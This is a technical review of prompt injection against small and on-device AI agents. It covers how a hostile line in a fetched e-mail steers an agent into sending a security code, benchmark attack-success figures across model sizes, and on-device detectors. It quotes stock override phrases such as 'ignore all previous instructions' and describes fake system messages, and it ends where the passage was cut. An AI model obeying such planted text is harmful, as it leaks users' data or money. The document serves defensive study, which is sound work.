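# Prompt injection in small and on-device AI agents: defences, blind spots and logs for investigation

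## What is prompt injection, and what limits does a small agent work under?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker plants text where the model will read it, and the model acts on that text as though it came from the user. In a chatbot, the usual result is a bad answer. An agent can do more harm because it is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools (programs that search, send, pay or delete), reading the results and acting again. A planted sentence can therefore cause it to send a message or make a payment.

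Many agents rely on large models in data centres. Others use small language models, which here means models with up to about 12 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). Some of these run on the user's own laptop, phone or single-board computer. Prompt injection works the same way on both kinds of agent, but they differ in how many defences the owner can put in place.

### How a planted sentence becomes an action

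*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the agent's loop into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch background documents and may reason in text about what to do next. The model then writes a tool call, which names a program and supplies its arguments. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs that program. The tool result goes into the context, the accumulated text from which the model produces its next output, and the loop begins again.

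Everything in that context forms one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A conventional program can take commands and data through different interfaces, but an agent's context has only separators, which label one stretch of text as the user's and another as a tool's. Nothing forces the model to follow these labels. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the weakness to the model working directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data. Training can make a model follow the labels more often, but it does not guarantee that the model always will.

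Suppose a user asks an assistant that can read a mailbox and send messages for a summary of today's unread mail. The model writes a tool call to fetch the mail, and the harness runs it and gets four messages. One of them, a parcel notice from a stranger, ends with an instruction to first forward the newest security code in the mailbox to an address the stranger controls. The harness appends all four messages to the context, as it should, so the context now holds instructions from both the user and the stranger. If the model follows the stranger's instruction, it writes one call to search for the code and another to send it. The second is a write call, which changes something in the world, while the search only reads. Both calls are well formed, and the harness runs them with the user's own account. The model then writes the summary, and if the summary is good, the user sees nothing wrong.

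This is indirect prompt injection, because the hostile instruction is in content that the agent fetches. In direct injection, the attacker types it into the user's side of the conversation, typically to override the developer's system prompt. Wang and colleagues add a third route, through the supply chain, in which the attacker poisons training data or a document database. The indirect route matters most for a personal assistant, because the owner has little reason to attack their own mailbox, while anyone with the address can send email to it.

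*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), a study of defences for small models, states the usual threat model, meaning the assumptions about who can do what. It treats the user, the request, the tools and their documentation as trusted, and tool results as untrusted. The attacker can write anything inside the e-mails, files, web pages, reviews or payment references that the agent reads, and succeeds when the agent makes a write call that serves the attacker's goal. This leaves out some real attacks, such as tampered tool descriptions. It also leaves out injections that only change the agent's answer, like a hotel listing with a hidden instruction to recommend that hotel.

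Tool results often have a legitimate role in steering an agent. One of AgentDojo's tasks asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, and the user wants the file to supply the details. Wang and colleagues call a task "context-dependent" when the agent is allowed to let what it reads determine what it does, and they find that existing defences and benchmarks largely overlook such tasks. A defence therefore has to separate legitimate influence from hijacking, because blocking all influence, though easier, breaks the task.

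### What a small device allows

Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStop*, list privacy, independence from the network and no usage fees as reasons to run an agent locally. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, describe voice agents built for smart-home hardware and cars.

The first limit is memory, because the whole model has to fit in it to run. Phones, tablets and ordinary computers have 2 to 16 GB, according to Pham and colleagues, and high-end laptops have up to 32 or 64 GB. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs over 14 GB, more than most flagship phones give to an app. Developers therefore quantize the model, storing most parameters in roughly 4 bits each. Even so, models above 9 billion parameters typically exceed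 a phone's memory. *CORE* (2025) tested a quantized 7-billion-parameter model on a Xiaomi 15 Pro phone. The model used less than 7 GB of memory and about eight processor cores, and each multi-step task took about 140 seconds of model time. A detector, a program that labels text as injection or harmless before the agent acts on it, has to fit in the memory that the model leaves free.

The Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, is a good low-end example of time and energy limits. Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026) ran a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on the 8 GB version in *Seeing at the Edge*, using both the board's own processor and an add-on accelerator, the Hailo-10H. The text requests averaged about 125 input tokens and 115 output tokens.

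| | Processor only | With accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Output speed (tokens per second) | 8.07 | 22.33 |
| Time per request (seconds) | 15.4 | 6.6 |
| Energy per request (joules) | 135 | 40 |
| Mean power draw (watts) | 8.66 | 5.97 |
| Load on the board's processor | 98.6% | 16.8% |

These figures apply to one installation. *Cloud to Edge* (2026) reports about 0.3 tokens per second for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same type of board without an accelerator, which is about 27 times slower. The model versions differ, and Liao and colleagues warn that results on such boards depend heavily on the serving software.

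These figures are also for single short replies. An agent task takes many model calls, and each call carries the context accumulated so far. Xu and colleagues counted 28,000 tokens per task for an undefended agent, averaged over 15 models, 13 of them between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters (including members of the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 4.2 8B). The Pi's processor took 0.8 seconds to read a prompt of about 125 tokens. At that pace, reading 28,000 tokens would take three minutes, not counting the time spent writing. The defence that used the most tokens in the same study used 93,700, which would take ten minutes to read. These are rough estimates, because long prompts may take longer per token than short ones, and software that caches the earlier context would save much of the work. Still, they show why a defence that adds little delay on a server can be too slow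 to use on a small device.

A defence that shares the agent's processor also slows the agent down. Liao and colleagues kept all four cores busy with an artificial load while a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model ran on them. The model's output speed fell by 45% and its energy per token more than doubled. When the model ran on the accelerator, the same load reduced its speed by only 12%. A real detector works in bursts, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. After 14 to 17 minutes of continuous work on the processor, the Pi became hot enough to throttle itself, and output speed ended about 24% lower.

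Laptops are more forgiving. On an Apple M1 Max machine, Pham and colleagues' agent with a 1.7-billion-parameter model took 20 to 37 seconds per web question and read 3,400 to 4,700 tokens. A failed question cost 44 to 98 milliwatt-hours, at most about 0.2% of a laptop battery. Their supervisor, which tries to stop doomed runs early, spends less than 0.01 milliwatt-hours per check, so a monitor can be very light indeed. (With the 1.7-billion-parameter model its predictions were no better than chance, which is a caution about what light monitors can see.)

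Small agents are also limited by connectivity, staffing and storage. A device that is offline cannot consult a detector in the cloud, fetch new detection rules or send its log elsewhere, but the planted message may already be in its synchronised mailbox. There is usually no security staff either. A company can pass a suspicious tool call to an analyst, but at home the owner has to judge it, despite wanting the agent in order to have fewer such questions to answer. The Raspberry Pi models used in *LLM-assisted Agentic Edge Intelligence Framework* (Dehury, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) keep their files on a microSD card, where a log shares limited space with the operating system and the model.

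### AgentDojo and the measures

Much of the evidence about defences comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four workplaces, called suites, filled with invented data. The counts below are from the first version.

| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Example of an attacker goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | E-mail a security code to the attacker |
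| Slack (chat and web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |

The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same suite, which originally gave 629 attacked cases. Version 1.2.2, which Xu and colleagues used, has the same 97 user tasks but 949 pairs. The attacker's goal requires a tool call in 929 of these pairs and only a sentence in the final answer in the other 20.

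The standard attack, called "important message" or *important_instructions*, addresses the model and the user by name and tells the agent that it must carry out the attacker's task before the original one. Its success depends heavily on wording. In the 2024 tests on GPT-4o, an injection that used no names succeeded in 45.8% of cases, and one that got the user's name wrong succeeded in 23.2%. AgentDojo places the injection in data that the agent must read to complete the user's task, so its results describe what happens once the agent has read the injection, not how often a hostile e-mail would reach an agent.

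Ordinary code does the scoring, by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account after the run. A language model acting as judge might fall for the same injection. Four measures recur in work of this kind:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's own task.
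- Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves the goal.
- False positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector wrongly flags.

The 15 undefended models in Xu and colleagues' study averaged 59.4% benign utility, 50.2% utility under attack and a 16.7% attack success rate.

None of these measures means much alone. An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. With one defence, no attack on Granite 4.2 8B succeeded, but the model completed only 4.7% of the attacked tasks. High utility under attack does not imply safety either. Debenedetti and colleagues define it as solving the task without adversarial side effects, but the published counts do not always fit that definition. Undefended Gemma 4 12B completed the user's task in 63.4% of 949 attacked runs, about 602, and carried out the attacker's goal in 357. These add up to more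 than 949, so it must have done both in some runs.

False positives accumulate over a task. If a detector wrongly flags a harmless tool result with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* results is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 2%, the chance over ten results is 18%. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a detector that checked every tool result and aborted the run at any alarm, and its false positives significantly reduced utility.

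Any AgentDojo score from a fixed attack text may overstate a defence's strength, because an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can succeed where the standard wording fails. The AgentDojo team therefore intended the benchmark to grow to include such attacks. In their survey of injection threats, however, Wang and colleagues found that defences were still tested mainly against hand-written templates, even though 14 of 37 attack papers used automated search to find effective wording. A low attack success rate on *important_instructions* is a minimum requirement for a defence, but it is weak evidence that the defence will stop other attacks.

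### Where a defence can act

In the mailbox example there were three chances to stop the stranger. A program could have examined the parcel notice before the model read it, and removed or flagged the last line. The model could have read the line and ignored it, because it was trained to treat tool results as data. If the model had instead followed the line and written the send call, code in the harness could have refused to run it because the user never mentioned the address. Wang and colleagues sort defences in the same way, into text, model and execution levels. They tested eight and found none that combined trustworthiness, utility and low latency. Text-level defences were efficient but gave no robust guarantee against sophisticated injections. Execution-level defences could enforce firm limits on actions, but they used up to three times the resources of the undefended agent or refused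 so early that complex tasks failed.

The harness usually writes the log, recording each tool call and result during the run. A log doesn't prevent anything, and it matters most when the other three have failed. Without it, the owner of that mailbox has a good summary and an unexplained item in the sent folder, but little evidence to connect them.

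## Are small models easier to hijack than large ones?

In some published tests, attacks succeed more often against larger models. In others, the smallest models are the most vulnerable, and a few tests show no pattern. Much of this conflict arises because a model too weak to finish the user's task is often too weak to finish the attacker's, so its low attack success rate can look like resistance.

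### More ability, more successful attacks

Xu and colleagues tested 15 undefended models on the same 929 attacked AgentDojo cases, using the same attack text. Three of the model families include more than one size, so models with similar origins can be compared. The last column of the table divides attack success by benign utility to correct roughly for ability, as the next part explains.

| Model | Benign utility | Successful attacks out of 929 | Attack success ÷ benign utility |
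|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.5% | 63 (6.8%) | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.0% | 115 (12.4%) | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4% | 181 (19.5%) | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0% | 278 (29.9%) | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 38.1% | 6 (0.6%) | 0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 49.5% | 75 (8.1%) | 0.16 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 81.4% | 357 (38.4%) | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.7% | 191 (20.6%) | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.8% | 114 (12.3%) | 0.13 |

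Attacks succeed more often against larger models in the Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families, with about a sixtyfold increase in Gemma-4. In Qwen3.5 they succeed less often against the larger model, but that comparison covers only two sizes.

Models of the same size also differ widely. Among the four models with about 8 billion parameters, the attacker succeeded 33 times against Llama 3.1, 131 times against Ministral 3, 181 times against Qwen3 and 296 times against Granite 4.2. Training can matter even among models of the same family and size. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B, completed 61.9% of the benign tasks, nearly twice the original's share, and successful attacks rose from 115 to 156.

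Xu and colleagues conclude that stronger undefended agents follow injections more often. Their counts broadly support this. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between benign utility and the number of successful attacks is about 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The main exception is Qwen3.5-9B, which has the highest benign utility but the fifth-lowest number of successful attacks.

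### Incapacity can look like resistance

For an attack to count as a success in AgentDojo, the agent has to reach the hostile text, adopt its goal and then carry that goal out. The attack success rate is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(reads the injection) × P(adopts the goal, having read it) × P(completes the goal, having adopted it)

Only the middle term measures resistance to injection. The other two depend on the agent's skill, because an agent that can't find the right e-mail never reads the injection, and one that can't write a valid payment call can't pay the attacker.

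Attacks succeed 6.8% of the time against Qwen3-1.7B and 38.4% of the time against Gemma-4-12B, but Qwen3-1.7B also completes only 17.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 81.4% for Gemma-4-12B. Suppose that the attacker's goals are about as hard as the user's, and that a model's chance of both reading an injection and being able to carry it out roughly equals its completion rate on ordinary tasks. That rate is then the ceiling on attack success, reached if the model adopts every hostile goal it reads. Attack success is 39% of the ceiling for Qwen3-1.7B and 47% for Gemma-4-12B, so the gap between them shrinks from almost sixfold to a ratio of about 1.2.

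On the same assumption, Qwen3.5-9B could have completed nearly all the attacker's goals. It completed 12.3% of the goals, or 13% of the most it could have completed. This is much better evidence of resistance, at least against this attack text, than Qwen3-1.7B's lower raw rate.

Across the Qwen3 family, the corrected figure rises only from 0.39 at 1.7B to 0.45 at 32B, so growing ability could account for most of the rise in successful attacks there, but it can't account for the rise in Gemma-4. Gemma-4-E2B completes more than twice as many benign tasks as Qwen3-1.7B, yet the attacker succeeded against it only six times. Either the model doesn't act on this attack text or something about the attacker's tasks makes this model in particular fail at them, and a count of completed goals can't distinguish the two.

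The assumption that the attacker's and user's goals are equally difficult is also shaky. An injection often spells out what to do, and its goal may need just one call. If the attacker's goals are easier, the true ceiling is higher and the correction overstates how readily a weak model obeys. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of goal matters a lot. On eight of the models, an injection that asked the agent only to fetch a web address succeeded in 85 of 168 runs (51%), compared with 17% for the standard attack. The two attacks used different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

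A better test would record each of the three steps separately, including failed attempts, because an agent that tries to send a security code to a stranger but gets the address format wrong did not resist the attack.

### When the attacker asks for something easy

The strongest evidence that small models are easier to hijack comes from summarising web pages, a task that needs no tools. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and other sources for instructions aimed at AI systems, and confirmed more than 15,000. They took 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page as plain text, HTML, the raw server response and a structured snapshot of the rendered page. The team checked the output of all 5,200 runs by hand.

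| Model class | Models | Followed the injection | Ended in an error | Flagged the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8B) | 3 | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium (8B to 70B) | 5 | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large (70B and above) | 3 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed, size unpublished | 2 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

Limited ability protects a small model much less in this test. The most common template tells the model to return random numbers, and others ask for a story or a fixed phrase, which even a weak model can produce. HTML and raw responses were too long for some models, especially small ones, and a model that fails before answering can't follow the injection, so results on those formats partly hide how easily small models are hijacked. On plain text, where only 0.7% of runs ended in an error, small models followed the injection in 8.0% of runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the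 other classes.

Still, the small class contained only three models (LFM2 2.6B, Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters), which is weak evidence for a claim about size. Medium models did slightly better than large ones, and the "medium" class includes Qwen3.5-9B, which can run on a laptop. The injections were also crude. Of those found on the web, 99% try to override the model's task directly, usually with some version of "ignore all previous instructions", and larger models may recognise that wording more often. Recognition does not guarantee safety, since in six runs a model identified the injection and obeyed it anyway.

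Attack success rates depend on the test as well as the model, as results for Llama 3.1 8B show. In Xu and colleagues' multi-step tasks, attacks on it succeeded 3.6% of the time, but the model could complete only 20.6% of the benign tasks. In a controlled test by Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, it completed every benign task and attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested injections in compliance documents, attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time. The attacks differed as well as the tasks, so the model's ability to complete the tasks does not explain the whole range.

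### Comparisons with simpler tasks

Yu and colleagues come closest to varying model size alone. They placed 40 hostile instructions in six framings and tested them on five sizes of Qwen-2.5. The 0.5B model completed 75% of the benign tasks and the 1.5B model 91.7%, while the three larger ones completed all of them. Attack success was 32.1% at 0.5B, 37.5% at 1.5B, 37.1% at 3B, 47.0% at 7B and 42.5% at 14B.

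Attack success therefore rises and then falls across the three models with perfect benign scores, and inability to do the benign task can't explain that pattern. Compression might explain some of the fall, because Yu and colleagues stored only the 14B model in 4-bit form. Llama 3.1 8B is nearly the same size as Qwen-2.5-7B and had the same perfect benign score, but attacks on it succeeded 20 percentage points less often. That difference is larger than the one between the 0.5B and 14B Qwen-2.5 models.

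The test in *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) is narrower still. A simulated robot reads the text on an object and a language model replies with a movement command, so following the attack requires almost no skill. Dorzhiev tried three hostile texts on five models, with 100 runs for each text. Gemma-3n-E4B, with about 4 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B obeyed all three every time. An 8B Llama 3 model and Qwen 2.5 7B ignored a plain instruction to disregard the earlier command but always obeyed a fake system message and a text that imitated chat markup. The settings made the models' answers nearly repeatable, so the 100 runs are weaker evidence than 100 independent trials would be. Dorzhiev also cautions that, with one model per size class, the test can't separate the effect of size from the effects of family, training and the company serving the model.

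One study of simple choices found that larger models are generally more vulnerable. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models choose the most relevant document for a search query. They then planted an injection in a document the model had passed over and checked whether the model changed its choice. Among the models tested, vulnerability rose fairly steadily with size in Gemma-3 (1B to 27B) but irregularly in Qwen3 (0.6B to 32B). A weak model can name the wrong document as easily as a strong one, so inability to carry out the attack is a poor explanation for the lower vulnerability of small models. However, a weak model may fail to understand the injection, which is another form of incapacity.

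Developers train models to follow instructions, so more capable models may also be better at following an attacker's instructions. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that models whose outputs were closer to reference answers also obeyed injections more often. Training models to resist injections can counteract this, and developers decide how much of that training each model gets.

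### Family and training

The largest comparison of commercial models supports the view that training matters more than general ability. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Entrants could see the conversation and the exact harmful action they had to cause. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took that action and its final answer showed no sign of it.

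Attack success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, correlated only weakly with attack success (*r* = −0.31, *p* = 0.3), and with so few models the correlation could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models (0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku).

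These rates depend partly on the attackers' skill and which models they chose to attack, though model names were hidden. Dziemian and colleagues therefore replayed 2,679 successful attacks against the models. Only 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, the most susceptible open-weight model in the replay. More of the replayed attacks had first succeeded against weaker models, so the replay is biased too. Several authors work for companies whose models were in the competition. None of the models with a published size is small enough for a phone or laptop, so the competition provides little direct evidence about on-device agents.

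In other tests of commercial models, attack success rates also did not consistently rise or fall with model size or age. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection in agents, a language model judged 26.3% of attacks successful on GPT-5, 12.6% on GPT-5.4 and 8.4% on GPT-5-Nano, which is the smallest of the three judging by its name. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was also 8.4%, but its task completion fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) found that attack success rates were generally similar among models from the same provider. Attacks almost never worked on models from OpenAI, Google and Amazon, while models from xAI, Qwen and Meta were more vulnerable.

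In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, attacks succeeded 83.8% to 89.7% of the time on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. Size may not explain this gap, because Claude Sonnet 5 is also a newer model from a different developer. Its resistance also varied by type of attack. Plain override attacks never worked on it, while attacks that aimed to falsify the document's content succeeded in 45% of trials.

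Small models also differ in how easily they can be hijacked. *Adversarial Reasoning Manipulation in Small Language Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested four open small models as agents. Across 300 samples, the mean attack success rate was 52.1%, with a spread of 23.5 percentage points between models. The paper attributes the spread mainly to the quality of instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. It tested no large models, so its results can't show that small models are worse. The samples also mixed direct injection, poisoned memory and attacks spread over several turns, so the mean is not comparable with an AgentDojo score.

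### Choosing a model for a device

Parameter count is a poor basis for choosing a safe agent. Attacks on small models sometimes succeed less often, but the evidence doesn't establish that small models resist injections better or that they are inherently worse. No study here varied size while holding both training and ability fixed. A useful test for a particular device would run the candidate models on the kinds of task the owner will give them, with and without attacks, at the compression level the device will use.

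An agent needs a new prompt injection test whenever its owner upgrades the model. Replacing Gemma-4-E2B with Gemma-4-12B would more than double the number of benign tasks the agent completes, but on the AgentDojo figures it would also raise successful attacks from 6 to 357. Choosing the weakest model for safety would mostly mean giving up the agent's usefulness. Seven of the 13 small models in Xu and colleagues' study completed more than half of the benign tasks, and the standard attack succeeded against those seven 12.3% to 38.4% of the time. Any small agent useful enough to deploy is therefore likely to need a defence beyond the model's own judgement.

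## Which detectors are small enough to run on a device?

A detector is the easiest defence to add to a finished agent, because it checks text without changing the model. Pattern rules, word-based classifiers and small neural classifiers all fit in memory beside a small agent. Some detectors use numbers that the agent's own model computes while processing the text, which takes almost no extra memory. Language models used as judges are a worse fit, since in the only comparison of judge sizes below, the one that worked well had 32 billion parameters, too many for a phone.

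Speed is harder to establish because most published timings come from server or gaming GPUs, and a few come from laptops. None of the detector timings below comes from a phone or a Raspberry Pi.

### Rules and word counts

The detectors that need the least computation search for fixed patterns. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that look for phrases such as "ignore the above", fake chat markup, HTML comments inside ordinary content, and text disguised by encodings such as base64. The rules need no training or GPU, and they checked 450 requests in about 0.1 seconds. However, they missed 65% of the attacks in that test, and a reworded attack gets past them easily.

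A word-based classifier converts a text into a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight learned from examples, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In devsdaddy's *OGL-Mini*, the numbers are word counts, adjusted so that common words matter less. The full version takes up 250 MB and finishes 95% of its checks within 5 milliseconds on one core of an N100, a low-power processor. A cut-down version for web browsers takes up 2.79 MB and needs 8 milliseconds. These are the developer's own figures, but they are the closest here to a measurement on weak hardware.

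*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeFuse, a word-based detector built for the narrower task of detecting injections triggered by a later event, such as an instruction to forward all emails when the user says "thanks".

DeFuse splits a document into overlapping windows of 15 words, with a new window starting every five words. FastText, a method for turning words into lists of numbers, converts each window into 384 numbers, which a linear classifier uses to score the window. The document's score is the highest window score. A classifier that scored the whole document at once could miss a short hostile sentence among hundreds of harmless words.

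Szczepaniak and colleagues timed DeFuse on a 16-core Apple laptop without using a GPU:

| Document length (words) | Windows | Mean time (ms) | 99% of checks within (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 18 | 0.90 | 2.76 |
| 500 | 98 | 2.89 | 9.78 |
| 2,000 | 398 | 9.83 | 18.27 |

Longer documents also give DeFuse more chances to raise a false alarm, just as a longer series of tool results does. If the windows' errors were independent, keeping the false positive rate at 5% for a document with *N* windows would require a rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/*N*) per window, which is about 0.05% for a 500-word document and 0.013% for a 2,000-word one. Overlapping windows share words, so their errors aren't independent, but Szczepaniak and colleagues did find that a single threshold did not suit all lengths, and they recommend setting it by document length.

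### Fine-tuned encoders

An encoder is a neural network that reads a text in one pass and outputs numbers instead of text. It uses word order, so it can distinguish "forward this to Anna, not the bank" from "forward this to the bank, not Anna", which contain the same words. Developers fine-tune the encoder (train it further) on examples labelled as attack or harmless. A final layer then converts its output into a probability of attack.

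Most of the encoders here derive from DeBERTa, a family of models from Microsoft. ProtectAI's detector has 184 million parameters, and Sovraine's *prompt-injection-onnx* packages it to run on an ordinary processor. *Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) describes another detector of that size. The much smaller *bert-tiny-injection-detector* has about 4.4 million parameters, but it is meant for "edge" servers in a content network, not for a user's device.

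Product names can understate size. According to StackOne's *training 22mb prompt injection classifier*, the "22M" version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has 70.8 million parameters, and the name counts only part of the model. Storing them all takes about 283 MB at 32 bits each, or 71 MB at 8 bits. A model with 184 million parameters takes 736 MB or 184 MB. The 8-bit version of a large encoder is therefore smaller than the full OGL-Mini, even though the encoder is a far more complex model.

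Timings on ordinary processors (CPUs) come mainly from developers testing their own products, such as Hlynai's *Prompt Injection Detector* and *Iniz Agent Guard*. Meta has published a timing for Prompt Guard 2 on an A100 server GPU but none on a CPU, according to *jailguard 0.1.2*, the documentation of a competing detector.

| Detector | Time per text (ms) | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semalith | 11.6 | RTX 4090 gaming GPU | Addagada |
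| Prompt Guard 2 | 31 | Apple M4 Max | Szczepaniak and colleagues |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 92 | A100 server GPU | *jailguard 0.1.2* |
| PIGuard | 43 | Apple M4 Max | Szczepaniak and colleagues |
| PIGuard | about 450 | A100 server GPU | Zhang and colleagues |
| Hlynai's detector | about 101 | Apple M1 | Hlynai |
| Iniz Agent Guard | about 94 | Intel laptop processor | *Iniz Agent Guard* |
| Iniz Agent Guard | 34 | Neural accelerator in the same laptop chip | *Iniz Agent Guard* |

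These figures can't be used to rank the detectors, because the tests used different texts and software. Half the texts in the laptop test had 37 words or fewer, which may partly explain why Prompt Guard 2 looks faster there than on a server GPU. PIGuard, a DeBERTa-derived detector trained to raise fewer false alarms, took ten times as long on the server as on the laptop. Its size probably doesn't explain the difference, since another DeBERTa detector with 184 million parameters took about 20 milliseconds per request in the same server test. The M4 Max includes a GPU, so its figures may not apply to a CPU alone.

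Only a rough estimate is available for a Raspberry Pi 5. In Liao and colleagues' test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 0.8 seconds to read about 125 tokens on the Pi's processor. If reading time scales with parameter count, a 184-million-parameter encoder would take about 0.1 seconds for the same text and about half a second for a 500-word email of about 650 tokens. Differences in software and numerical precision could change these times considerably.

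Encoders can also process only a limited amount of text at once. Semalith cuts off everything after 256 tokens, and orel12's *edge-guard*, a 70.8-million-parameter detector for small devices, has a limit of 128. If the earlier parcel notice were 500 words long, neither detector would process an instruction in its last line. The harness can split the email into pieces, but that would take at least three passes with Semalith and six with edge-guard, and each pass could raise a false alarm.

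Compression can break an encoder on some processors. orel12 found that the 8-bit version of edge-guard worked almost exactly like the original on an ARM chip, but the same file flagged every harmless text on x86 processors without VNNI instructions. Intermediate sums had overflowed their 16-bit limit, and compressing the model with a narrower range of values fixed the problem. An owner therefore needs to test the compressed file on the actual device. Apart from this problem, orel12 advises against deploying edge-guard as it stands, mainly because it flags too many harmless texts that contain words common in attacks.

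### Using the agent's own activations

While a language model reads, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate the probability of an attack:

P(attack) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned values, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Qwen3-4B produces 2,560 activations per token at each layer, so a probe for one layer needs 2,561 parameters, or about 10 KB.

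A probe adds little time and memory only if the agent's own model supplies the activations. PIShield, a probe that Szczepaniak and colleagues tested, uses the activations for the last token at the 13th layer of Llama 3.1 8B. If the agent already runs on that model, extracting and scoring the activations takes about 0.6 milliseconds. The agent in their test ran on a different model, so Llama had to process every text separately, which took 139 milliseconds on the M4 Max and would have required memory for a second 8-billion-parameter model.

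In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that probes on every layer of Qwen3-4B could tell attacks from harmless text with at least 80% accuracy. But probes on early layers were easier to fool with disguised spelling, such as digits in place of letters.

To find which layers influence whether the model follows an attack, the researchers took runs in which it did and replaced the activations at one layer with the average from runs in which it resisted. This had little effect at layers up to 18 of 36. At layer 24, it made the model resist in about nine in ten runs. Detection also worked best at layer 24 among the layers tested. Most of these attacks were in the user's message, so a probe may not work equally well on tool results.

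Probes suit local agents because the owner has the model's weights, but the software running the model must also expose its activations. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so replacing the agent's model means training a new probe. A probe can flag hostile text only after the model has read it. The harness can still refuse the next tool call, but to remove the text it has to rerun the model on a clean context.

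### A language model as judge

A judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether a text contains an injection. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge each tool result before the agent sees it. If the judge finds an injection, it copies out the hostile words. Ordinary code then finds those words in the tool result, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them. The agent continues with the rest.

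With GPT-4.1 as judge, PromptArmor missed 0.13% of the contaminated tool results in AgentDojo and wrongly flagged 0.56% of the clean ones. Small judges did much worse. Qwen3-0.6B wrongly flagged 62.57% of clean results. When it reasoned in text before answering, it missed 75.71% of the contaminated ones. Qwen3-8B missed 26.59% of contaminated results without reasoning and 15.78% with it. Qwen3-32B made almost no errors, but its parameters alone would take about 16 GB at 4 bits each.

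Weaker judges may also need more explanation in their prompts. GPT-3.5 could not interpret the term "prompt injection" and missed 60.24% of contaminated results. Adding a definition to its prompt reduced the miss rate to 15.74% but raised the false alarm rate from 0.06% to 11.24%.

The agent's own model can act as the judge, which avoids storing a second one, but this still adds a delay because the model has to read each tool result an extra time and write an answer. Shi and colleagues report no timings. At the speeds Liao and colleagues measured for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Raspberry Pi's processor, reading a 500-word email would take about four seconds and copying out a 50-token injection another six. Even on an RTX 4090, Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety model, took 387 milliseconds in Addagada's measurements, compared with 11.6 for Semalith on texts of the same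 length.

A judge is also vulnerable to prompt injection. StackOne gives the example of a tool result containing a command to ignore the judge's instructions and treat the text as harmless.

### Running a cheap check first

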